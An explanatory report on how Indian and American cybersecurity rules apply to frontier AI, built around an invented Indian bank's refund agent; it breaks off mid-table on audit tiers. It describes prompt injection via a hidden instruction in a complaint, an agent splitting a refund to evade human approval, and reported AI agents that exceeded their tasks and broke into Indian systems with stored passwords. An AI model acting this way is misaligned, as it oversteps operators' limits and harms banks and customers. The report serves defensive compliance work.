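# Applying national cybersecurity standards to frontier AI models: India, the United States and elsewhere

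## Cybersecurity standards and what a frontier model adds to them

Cybersecurity standards are rules and recommendations for protecting computer systems and the information they hold. Governments, industry bodies and international committees write them, and organisations follow them because a law, regulator or customer requires it, or as a precaution. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces American federal guidance on handling cybersecurity incidents back to 1991.

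These standards were written for ordinary software, whose behaviour follows from code that an engineer can read and correct. The behaviour of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, comes from a huge collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The model takes plain-language instructions from almost any text that reaches it. Increasingly, it also works as an agent, which plans steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payment systems. India and the United States are both working out how far the existing standards apply to such models. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published guidelines for auditing AI systems on 4 November 2026, and the American standards body, NIST, is drafting AI versions of two of its best-known documents.

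### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most security standards start from three properties. One is confidentiality, which means that only people with permission can read something. For a frontier model, the obvious example is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

Integrity means that nobody changes something without permission. Checking a model's weights file for changes can miss a violation, because an attacker can alter how the model behaves before the file is saved by slipping false examples into the training data (data poisoning). The file will still pass the check because it is exactly the one the developer saved.

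Availability means the system works when its users need it. If an attacker knocks out the servers that run a hosted model, every product built on the model stops at once, including those of companies the attacker wasn't targeting.

American agencies have applied the three properties to AI more or less unchanged. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, gives a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information on any of them. The definition doesn't cover a harmful answer to a customer if the model's weights stay secret, its files stay intact and its servers stay up.

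### The agencies

CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is India's national agency for responding to cyber incidents, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. According to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a note from the government's press office, it handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025 and has approved ("empanelled") 231 firms to carry out security audits. It also oversees a separate response team for the financial sector.

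The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes standards and measurement methods but does not police private companies. Its AI centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is the AI industry's main contact in the US government and tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is relevant to how seriously an American developer should take an Indian guideline.

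The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps operators of American critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, defend themselves. In the background to its performance goals, CISA (2023) reported that it regularly saw operators who had not sufficiently applied even essential security practices.

### What the documents are called, and what each kind does

A law is passed by a legislature, as India's Information Technology Act of 2000 was. LawGist's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency* sets out two separate powers that section 70B of the Act gives CERT-In. CERT-In can issue guidelines, advisories and white papers, and it can demand information from companies and give them directions. The section also covers failure to comply with those demands and directions. A binding direction is an order made under a power like the second.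 The most relevant example here is CERT-In's directions of April 2022, which require organisations to report certain incidents within six hours.

A guideline describes good practice, usually at length. An advisory is shorter and more urgent, warning of a current threat and telling people how to respond. The label alone does not determine whether a document is legally binding. CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025 state that they bind auditors and audited organisations, whereas the AI guidelines of November 2026 contain no equivalent statement, as The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) points out.

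The American documents are mostly voluntary and build on one another. The broadest is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile selects and ranks those outcomes for one setting or kind of organisation. NIST's profile for AI, the *Cyber SI Profile*, is still a draft under review. A control is a single safeguard that someone can check, and NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls. An overlay adapts such a catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays for AI in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers who build models.

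One example is the principle that an AI agent should have no more access than its job needs. The framework states it as an outcome, and a profile can mark it as urgent for organisations that run agents. The catalogue has a control for it, called "least privilege", and an overlay can explain what least privilege means when a model, rather than a person, uses an account.

The final check is an audit, in which an auditor gathers evidence and compares what an organisation does with what a standard requires. An audit is useful only if the auditor is independent, so CERT-In's 2025 guidelines forbid making the auditor's fee depend on the result, as Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* explains.

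### Why American documents now say "SI"

Anyone looking up these documents will find a change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and official letters. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

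| Name before the order | Name now |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Artificial Intelligence Security Center, at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Super Intelligence Security Center |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cyber SI Profile |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |

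The order's text, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "SI" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A bank's fraud-scoring tool is therefore "SI", even though "superintelligence" ordinarily means an AI that outdoes people at everything. One of NIST's planned overlays is for "Predictive SI". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

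Agencies do not have to change older documents, so the draft profile still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, while its web page uses "SI". A search for only one of these names will miss part of the record.

### The parts of a frontier AI system

Protecting "the model" means protecting much more than one file. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with training data, much of it text written by strangers. Training runs on large clusters of specialised chips and produces the weights, along with configuration settings. To sell access, the developer loads the weights onto serving infrastructure, the machines that receive customers' requests and return the model's answers. A customer that uses the model in a product or organisation is called the deployer.

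The software around the model supplies standing instructions, filters what goes in and out, and connects the model to tools. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes this layer in its definition of an agent, which is at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools and lets it choose among actions. The tools need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that other computers accept as proof of permission. Security teams have always guarded credentials, but having a model decide when to use them is new.

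This changes the work of defenders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists some of the difficulties that participants raised at the NIST workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. Monitoring networks, devices and accounts can miss prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Cutting one machine off from the network may not stop an agent that also has access to several other services. And because a model can answer differently under similar conditions, investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. These are practitioners' reports, not measurements, but they all concern standard controls that rely on software staying in one place and behaving the same way each time.

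### An invented case: payment disputes at an Indian bank

The following example is invented and recurs throughout. An American developer trains a frontier model and hosts it on machines it controls. A bank in India pays to use the model over the internet through a programming interface (API). The bank's engineers have built an agent on top of the model to handle payment disputes. When a customer complains that a transfer went wrong, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the transaction and decides what to do. It can refund up to 10,000 rupees on its own, but a human must approve anything larger.

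The setting is realistic enough. India's main instant-payment system, UPI, processed more than 21 billion transactions in December 2025, according to the press office, so even a tiny dispute rate creates a lot of work. CERT-In's AI guidelines also cover models that an organisation uses through an API, and Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that they extend to foreign companies serving Indian users.

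Neither company can see the whole system.

| Part | What the bank can inspect | What the developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Nothing beyond what the developer chooses to disclose | Everything, though not who wrote each piece of text |
| Serving infrastructure | Errors and response times | The machines, their logs and who has access |
| The model's steps towards an answer | The answers and the tool requests that come back | The full output, for as long as it keeps records |
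| Agent software and standing instructions | Everything | The instructions in each request, but not the bank's code |
| Tools and credentials | Everything, including what each account may do | The model's requests to use a tool, but not whether the bank's systems obeyed |
| Customer and payment records | Everything | Only the extracts that the agent sends |

The split depends on who runs the agent. If the bank had bought a finished agent hosted by a vendor, the vendor would hold the record of the agent's steps, and the bank would have only the logs of its own systems. A security company's co-founder makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence.

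An auditor hired by the bank can see only what the bank can see. The auditor depends on assurance reports and any rights in the bank's contract to check everything on the developer's side. That is why The Quint's opinion piece *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* argues for contracts that secure audit rights, notice of changes to the model and prompt warning of incidents.

### Three problems under one name

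Suppose the agent pays out a refund that it should have refused. This could be an example of any of the three problems that people lump together as "AI security".

The problem may be an attack on the model. For example, a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to approve a refund, and the AI agent follows it. Raunak and Cihon put prompt injection in this category, along with model theft, data poisoning and compromised suppliers. Existing standards fit this category best because it involves an attacker, a target and a security property that failed.

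An attacker may use a model to carry out the attack. For example, a fraudster asks another AI system to forge a convincing receipt, and the bank's agent, working as intended, accepts it even though nobody has broken into a system. Nelson's slides describe AI in this role as a deceiver that, for instance, writes better phishing messages, or as a "force-multiplier" that runs an attacker's campaign. The victim need not use AI, so this problem reaches organisations that would not think to read a document on AI systems.

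Even without an attacker, the agent might split one large refund into several small ones to avoid waiting for human approval and clear a backlog faster. The American agencies call this a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent that follows an attacker's injected text counts as instructed, so a refund triggered by the hidden instruction in the complaint would not be a control incident, even though the bank loses the same money.

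This last kind of harm has already occurred in India. In October 2026 CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had exceeded their tasks and entered Indian computer systems without permission. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reported that in one case the agents used passwords that a company had stored in plain text. The developers had control incidents to deal with, but for the Indian companies these were break-ins much like any other.

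The standards divide the subject in different ways. Raunak and Cihon group misuse and malfunction together, separate from attacks on AI. The draft profile has headings for securing AI systems, attacks that use AI and defence that uses AI, but none for an agent that misbehaves unprompted. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a separate part of its incident guide for misuse and malfunction, because a technically secure system can still do harm.

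The bank's payment ledger would look much the same in all three versions, with a valid account sending money to a customer. The complaint text might reveal the hidden instruction, and a close look at the receipt might reveal the forgery. The bank would probably need the developer's records to learn why the agent split a refund without being told to.

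## Working out which Indian and American rules bind whom

Whether the bank can insist on seeing those records depends on the developer's legal duties to it, and most documents in this field impose none on the developer. The bank should first establish which documents bind whom, because otherwise it could spend months on a 107-page guideline that carries no penalty and overlook an eight-page order that carries a prison term.

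A document's legal force usually depends on the provision its issuer relied on, the people it addresses, the date it takes effect and the penalty for ignoring it. Where those are missing, another rule or a contract may still make the document compulsory, so a reader also has to check anything that refers to it.

### India: from the statute down

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act makes it a crime to disobey CERT-In's orders or withhold information it has demanded, but not to ignore its advice. The punishment is up to a year in prison, a fine or both. An amendment in force from 30 November 2023 raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million, as MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) records. The amendment also extended the Act's residual penalty, which applies where no other penalty does, beyond rules and regulations to "directions or orders",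 but not to guidelines.

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) is a binding order in this sense. It names the legal power behind it, addresses every company, among others, sets a start date 60 days after issue and warns of punishment. Besides reporting incidents, companies must keep logs of all their systems for 180 days within India, synchronise their clocks with approved time servers and name a contact person for CERT-In. The directions came out seven months before ChatGPT, yet their list of reportable incidents includes attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems.

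CERT-In promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* to use its power to punish "reasonably", and only when non-compliance is deliberate. The FAQs are not a legal document, and they still list the old fine. According to The Quint, replies to right-to-information requests in early 2023 showed that only 15 entities had reported incidents on time and that CERT-In had no figures on overall compliance.

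It is harder to tell whom the audit policy guidelines of July 2025 bind. CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) cites section 70B as its authority, but binds only those audited organisations "covered under the relevant provisions", a phrase open to argument. The guidelines address organisations that either need an audit or want one, and word the yearly audit as an expectation. *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies* (Aryan, 2025) went further, reporting that every organisation with digital systems now had to have a yearly outside audit. Almost all the penalties in the guidelines are for auditors, who can be put on a watch list, suspended or removed from the approved list.

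Banks have less room than most companies to argue that the 2025 guidelines don't apply to them. Firms regulated by the Reserve Bank of India must already use CERT-In's empanelled auditors for their mandatory cybersecurity audits, according to Mondaq, so the guidelines reach banks through their own regulator.

### The dispute over the November 2026 guidelines

The AI Security Auditing Guidelines of 4 November 2026 lack most of what makes the 2022 directions binding. Hindustan Times noted that the text gives no legal provision, start date or consequence for ignoring it, but the same article said organisations were "required" to carry out assessments. Aryan's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* also listed things that companies "must" do. Both reporters were following the guidelines' own wording, which often sounds mandatory.

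Mint reported instead that the guidelines bind only empanelled auditors. An official told the newspaper that the guidelines were for auditors examining a large company's AI systems, and that turning them into law was "a completely separate matter" under discussion at the ministry. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation doubted that a non-binding text would have much effect on the industry.

Lawyers have been more careful. The article in The Legal 500 says it is premature to treat every measure as immediately enforceable, and advises companies to separate the new material from duties they already had under the 2022 directions. This caution is more persuasive because the article's author sells compliance software and would gain from exaggerating the burden.

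The official's account fits the documents best, but it understates the effect on an audited company. Under the July 2025 guidelines, everything CERT-In issues as a guideline falls within the scope of an audit by default, and audited organisations must build it into their audit programmes. An empanelled auditor who examines the bank's dispute agent should therefore test it against the November text. If the agent falls short, the bank has not committed an offence, but it does have an audit finding. It must fix the problem, or the head of the organisation must formally accept the risk. This conclusion comes from reading the two documents together, and CERT-In could confirm or reject it.

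A sector regulator could also quickly change whom the rules bind. The November guidelines name the Reserve Bank among their intended users, and they would bind banks if the Reserve Bank instructed banks to follow them.

### Guidelines aimed at suppliers

The Indian document most directly aimed at the developer came out five months earlier. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), dated 10 June, is addressed to global and domestic technology providers operating in India, including those that supply APIs. CERT-In asks them to tell it and affected customers about serious vulnerabilities immediately, to supply a bill of materials and to have senior managers sign a commitment to comply. Under a heading on "enforcement", CERT-In and Indian customers may inspect and attack-test a supplier's products.

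Lawyers disagree about how much of this is compulsory, but the text gives little support for treating it as binding. CERT-In introduced it as "guidelines / recommendations", nearly every request uses "should" or "advised", and no penalty appears under the enforcement heading. Mondaq's *CERT-In’s New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines* nevertheless presents the contents as direct obligations that CERT-In itself may enforce, even against vendors abroad. The request about vulnerabilities also goes beyond the binding rules, because CERT-In's FAQs on the 2022 directions say that reporting a vulnerability is voluntary when no incident is connected with it. The attack tests would need the developer's agreement, since a guideline can't give an Indian bank permission to break into machines in the United States.

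A supplier would still be unwise to ignore the document. CERT-In can give directions to "any other person", so it could turn a recommendation into an order without going back to Parliament. Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026), lawyers at the Indian firm Khaitan & Co, similarly considered CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint on AI-assisted attacks non-binding but a sign of what regulators will come to expect. They thought an AI-enabled incident might push the government to intervene soon.

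The India AI Governance Guidelines, published by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025, are non-binding principles for the whole economy. They cover deployers as well as developers, which Dahiya (2025), in *Why India's New AI Guidelines Matter To Every Business*, considered their striking feature. They matter legally mainly for who gets to make the rules. Chambers and Partners' *MeitY unveils India's approach towards regulating artificial intelligence* explains that the ministry left AI rules to each sector's regulator and had no plan for a single AI law. India still had no such law when Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) surveyed the field in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A bank should therefore expect new binding rules on AI to come from the Reserve Bank first.

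### How far Indian rules reach abroad

CERT-In claims broad jurisdiction. The November guidelines cover services to Indian users and any system that processes Indian data, and Mint named the American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among those covered. According to the FAQs, the binding 2022 directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in matters of cyber incidents. A provider with no office in India must still name a contact person if it serves users there.

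The statute is narrower. According to Indian Kanoon's *Section 75 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, the Act covers an offence committed abroad by a person of any nationality if the conduct involves a computer, system or network located in India. If the developer's agent breaks into a server in Mumbai and the developer doesn't report it, an Indian computer is plainly involved. If thieves copy the model weights from a data centre in Oregon, no Indian computer is involved, and CERT-In's claim to a report looks weak. A breach of the developer's American servers that exposes the bank's customer records is less clear. The records came from the bank's computers, but the failure happened elsewhere, and a court could rule either way.

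Even where the Act applies, CERT-In may struggle to punish anyone. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign criminal penalties. A developer with an Indian subsidiary, local staff or money owed by Indian customers has more to lose than one that only answers API requests from overseas. So far CERT-In has relied on cooperation. The Indian Express reported that the agency learned of the October 2026 intrusions through voluntary disclosures, and a senior official told the paper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

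The bank's remaining option is its contract with the developer, which can make audit rights and log-keeping conditions of purchase. If the developer breaches those terms, the bank can bring an ordinary commercial claim without having to show that Indian criminal law applies in Oregon. But the contract can't transfer the bank's own duties to the developer. According to CERT-In's FAQs, the duty to report is non-transferable and overrides any confidentiality clause.

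### How voluntary American standards become compulsory

Since NIST does not police companies, its documents become binding only when somebody with legal or commercial power adopts them.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to protect their systems, including those that contractors run for them. A mandatory federal standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their safeguards from NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. A 2017 executive order also required agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework. The new AI documents aren't automatically binding. An agency must follow a particular overlay only if its own policy or the White House budget office requires it.

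The same standards apply to companies that sell to the government. A developer that offers a hosted model to federal agencies will usually need approval under FedRAMP, the programme for vetting cloud services, whose requirements are based on the catalogue. Defence contractors that hold sensitive information must follow a related NIST document, SP 800-171. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in CMMC, a certification scheme to check that they comply.

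A false claim of compliance can be expensive for an American defence contractor. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had given itself a score of 104 out of 110 on SP 800-171. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, but MORSECORP left the old figure in the government's database for almost a year. NIST wrote the standard, but the penalty came from the contract and the law against defrauding the government.

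Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft. The framework is to build on existing schemes, including NIST's publications and CMMC, and apply to companies through procurement rules. Because the section is addressed to the Pentagon, developers have no obligations under it until they sign a contract containing the requirements.

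Courts provide a less predictable route. In a negligence case, the court decides whether a company took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is useful but not conclusive evidence of what that means. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because neither had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A developer that follows a NIST document written before AI agents were a concern could face the same argument.

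Some states give more certainty. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against certain claims over stolen personal data if they reasonably conform to one of the listed frameworks, which include several of NIST's. The defence would not help with a wrongly paid refund. A company that advertises its compliance with NIST also takes on a risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against false claims about security.

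### California and New York

Two states regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also explain how the company takes national and international standards into account.

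The law sets no minimum level of security. Each developer chooses its own measures, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer fails to follow them. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones. The law's definition also excludes developers that train very capable models with fewer operations than the computing threshold.

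New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their models. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The federal government has tried to block such laws. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The order did not change developers' duties under either state's law, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. A developer that wants to stop complying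 needs an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### The rules in the bank's case

The table assumes that the developer is large enough, and its model used enough computing power, for the state laws to apply. It also assumes that the developer has no federal customers.

| Party | Document | Binding? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | CERT-In directions, 2022 | Yes | An order under section 70B, with criminal penalties |
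| Bank | Audit policy guidelines, 2025 | Yes, for its audits | The Reserve Bank requires an empanelled auditor |
| Bank | AI audit guidelines, 2026 | Indirectly | The 2025 guidelines bring them into the audit |
| Auditor | Both sets of audit guidelines | Yes | CERT-In can suspend or remove an auditor |
| Developer | CERT-In directions, 2022 | Sometimes | The incident must involve a computer in India |
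| Developer | AI audit and supplier guidelines, 2026 | No, unless the contract adopts them | Neither contains a penalty for suppliers |
| Developer | NIST framework, catalogue and overlays | No, unless a contract adopts them | NIST does not regulate companies |
| Developer | SB 53 | Yes | It exceeds the computing and revenue thresholds |
| Developer | RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As for SB 53 |
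| Both companies | India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | No | The ministry issued them as principles |

None of the binding entries gives the bank a right to the developer's records of why its agent split a refund. CERT-In could demand those records if its power extends to them, but the bank has to negotiate for them before it signs the contract.

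## Listing, rating and auditing an AI system under CERT-In's guidelines

CERT-In's guidelines of November 2026 cover listing, rating and auditing an AI system. The organisation that uses the AI does the first two, and the auditor checks its work. Before an empanelled auditor examines the dispute agent, the bank should have listed the agent's components and rated how much harm it could do. The rating determines how thorough the audit is.

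### Finding the AI

The Legal 500 recommends that a bank start with an inventory of its AI, including in-house applications, AI features in purchased software, services reached through an API, and pilots that have informally come into everyday use. For each one, the bank should record the purpose, owner, users, supplier, data and degree of autonomy.

The hard part of listing AI systems is finding the ones employees use without telling anyone, often called shadow AI. The Quint cites a 2026 IBM study that linked shadow AI to an extra 17.9 million rupees in the cost of an average Indian data breach, or about 7% of the 255-million-rupee average. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, because a company that loses track of its AI tools may be careless about other things too.

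The guidelines don't cover programs that follow fixed rules and have learned nothing from data, so the bank could leave out an old script that automatically refunds any transfer the ledger shows twice. The bank can't leave out the dispute agent just because someone else built the model.

### The AI bill of materials

According to Hindustan Times, organisations that run AI in production must also keep an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), as detailed as the system's complexity and risk require. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a bill of materials lists a program's components. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its lists and find the affected programs within minutes.

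CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) gives 19 minimum fields for an AIBOM. The law firm behind AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) described those guidelines as voluntary, but the November 2026 text makes the record something that auditors check. This is how far the bank could get with the dispute agent:

| Field | What the bank can enter | Can the bank fill it? |
|---|---|---|
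| Model name | The name used in the developer's API | Yes |
| Model version | The version label, with no way to confirm that the weights behind it are unchanged | Partly |
| Model type | Text generation, with requests to use tools | Yes |
| Model developer | The American company | Yes |
| Licensing information | The API's terms, but not the licences of components inside the service | Partly |
| Software dependencies | The libraries in the bank's agent, but not the serving software | Partly |
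| Models and algorithms | Any models the bank added, and whatever the developer has published about its own | Partly |
| Performance metrics | Results of the bank's own tests on past disputes | Yes |
| Data source | At most, the developer's general description | No |
| Data sets | Nothing | No |
| Hardware | Nothing about the machines that run the model | No |
| Security requirements | The bank's encryption and access rules, plus the developer's assurance report | Partly |
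| Input | Complaints and transaction records | Yes |
| Output | Replies to customers and requests to use tools | Yes |
| Intended usage | Deciding payment disputes | Yes |
| Out-of-scope usage | Loan decisions, for example, and anything the developer's terms forbid | Yes |
| Environmental impact | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it | No |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in the bank's own software, and weaknesses in the model that tests or the developer reveal | Partly |
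| Attestations | A signature on the AIBOM, but not on the model | Partly |

The bank can complete eight fields, partly complete seven and provide almost nothing for four. It does best on the fields about how it uses the model. The fields on training data stay blank, though that is where a poisoned dataset would show up, if at all.

CERT-In's technical guidelines cover the case where a supplier provides no bill of materials. In their example, a contractor builds a data-analysis program for a government body and finds that the company behind the program's database never wrote one, so the contractor writes it. The database is PostgreSQL, whose code anyone can download and read. The bank can't inspect a hosted model this way, so it can only ask the developer for the missing entries, preferably before signing the contract.

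CERT-In suggests including "detailed scripts, model weights, and configuration settings" in the AIBOM so that other people can reproduce a model's results. That makes sense for a small model that a company trained for itself, but it would be dangerous for the developer of a closed frontier model, because every customer would receive the weights, which the developer most needs to keep secret. The technical guidelines call for encryption and access limits on AIBOM data, but a developer is still likely to refuse to share the weights, and an auditor shouldn't hold the refusal against the bank.

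The 2025 fields also leave out much of what makes an agent risky, including its standing instructions, its tools and the accounts that the tools use. The November 2026 guidelines partly fix this by describing an AIBOM as a record of models, datasets, prompts, tools and software. The bank should therefore add its own rows, starting with the current version of the agent's instructions and the account it uses to issue refunds, including that account's limits. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued jointly with CERT-In and agencies from several other countries, suggests that the fields aren't settled. It acknowledges that AI software and cloud services may need additional elements, and the bank's agent is both.

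The vulnerabilities field has a different problem, which is that it doesn't suit prompt injection well. CERT-In recommends that when a flaw comes to light, suppliers to the public sector send customers a notice with one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. This works for a bug in a software library, because the supplier can release a version without it. Developers can make a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in a complaint, but no release has eliminated prompt injection, so an accurate notice would list the model as "affected" indefinitely.

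An AIBOM also becomes inaccurate if it isn't updated when the system changes. CERT-In recommends keeping a history of each model's versions and retraining, and using standard machine-readable formats so that software can update the record. The bank can automate updates for its own code, but it depends on the developer to announce changes to the model.

### Rating what could go wrong

The bank next scores the agent from one to four on each of eight factors. The guidelines combine the scores into a composite and use score bands to convert it into one of four risk tiers (low, moderate, high or critical). The Legal 500 names seven of the factors: the seriousness of possible harm, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the scale of impact, exposure, reversibility and how well anyone can assess the system. It refers readers to section 5 of the guidelines for the full method, which anyone rating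 a real system will need for the score bands and the eighth factor.

The scores measure inherent risk, meaning the harm the system could do if its safeguards failed. Even if the bank has bought an excellent monitoring tool that flags suspicious refunds, the tool doesn't lower the system's first rating.

Leaving safeguards out of the rating avoids circular reasoning, though it may seem unfair to a careful bank. The rating determines how closely an auditor examines the safeguards. If the bank could claim a lower rating because of its safeguards, it would get a lighter audit on the assumption that they work, which is what the audit is supposed to establish. Safeguards also change more easily than the system's purpose. An engineer can switch off a monitoring tool, and nobody would think to redo the rating.

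The careful bank still benefits later, because its audit should produce fewer findings. It can also lower the rating by making the agent less powerful, such as by removing its access to records it doesn't need. Rewarding this is probably better than rewarding safeguards added to an agent with too much access. According to The Legal 500, controls don't "automatically" justify a lower tier, so it's unclear whether a bank could argue for a lower tier after an auditor has tested its controls.

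Information missing from the AIBOM does not in itself justify a low score, so a bank that knows nothing about the training data can't give a score of one because it found no problem.

### Scoring the dispute agent

The scores below are one plausible set of judgments, on a scale where four is the riskiest. The middle column is for the agent as the bank built it, and the columns on either side differ only in how much human approval the agent needs.

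| Factor | Human approves every payment | Human approves payments above 10,000 rupees | No human approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of harm | 2 | 2 | 3 | Without approval, nothing limits the size of a single mistake |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | 4 | The agent goes from recommending, to acting within a limit, to acting freely |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | 3 | It reads customers' payment records |
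| Scale of impact | 3 | 3 | 3 | Any customer with a disputed transfer may depend on it |
| Exposure | 4 | 4 | 4 | Anyone with an account can send it text |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | 3 | A fraudster can withdraw a refund before the bank notices |
| Ability to assess | 3 | 3 | 3 | The bank has the agent's logs but can't inspect the model |
| Total of these seven | 20 | 21 | 23 | |

Human approval is arguably the most important design choice in the system, yet it changes only two of the seven scores and moves the total by only three points on a scale from 7 to 28. If the factors count equally, a one-point disagreement between two honest raters about data sensitivity could cancel out the difference between an agent that pays small refunds alone and one that can't pay anything alone. CERT-In could reduce such disagreements by publishing worked examples for each sector, as The Quint proposes.

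Human approval is also hard to classify. It is a safeguard, which shouldn't lower the first rating, but it also determines how autonomous the agent is, which is one of the factors in that rating. The bank can settle this by looking at what enforces the approval. If the payment system blocks every payment until an employee signs off, the agent can't pay anyone by itself, so a lower autonomy score is fair. If the only barrier is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to ask first, the bank should score the agent as if the line weren't there, because the agent could ignore it while following an attacker's hidden instruction or trying to clear a backlog.

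### Triggers that raise the tier

A composite score can hide one serious risk when the other factors are reassuring, so the guidelines include triggers that can put a system in a higher tier whatever its total. One trigger, according to the Legal 500, is privileged access to production environments, meaning the live systems a business runs on. Another is that people can't reliably stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state.

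Whether the dispute agent has privileged access depends on the account it runs on. The agent acts on the bank's live payment system, but "privileged" in computer security usually refers to an administrator's powers, such as changing other accounts or switching off logs. An account that can only issue refunds up to a limit probably isn't privileged. Engineers in a hurry sometimes give a new tool an existing account that already works, however. If the agent runs on the payment team's administrator account, the trigger applies even though the agent never uses most of those powers.

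Stopping the agent looks easy because the bank can cancel its credentials, but rolling back is harder. The bank can correct its own ledger, though it may not recover money that a customer has already moved elsewhere. It also cannot return to last month's model if the developer has withdrawn it. A strict auditor could treat either problem as a failure to roll back, while a lenient one could accept that cancelling the credentials puts the agent into a safe state. The bank would have a stronger case if it had practised the shutdown and recorded how long it took.

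The agent's average score is three out of four and there is no clear trigger, so a high rating looks reasonable. The rest of the example assumes that rating.

### What each tier requires

The main differences between the tiers are who does the checking and how often.

| Tier | Who checks | How often | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation itself | Self-assessment or a basic internal review | Simplified paperwork for small firms and start-ups |
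| Moderate | An empanelled auditor | At least once a year | More formal documentation |
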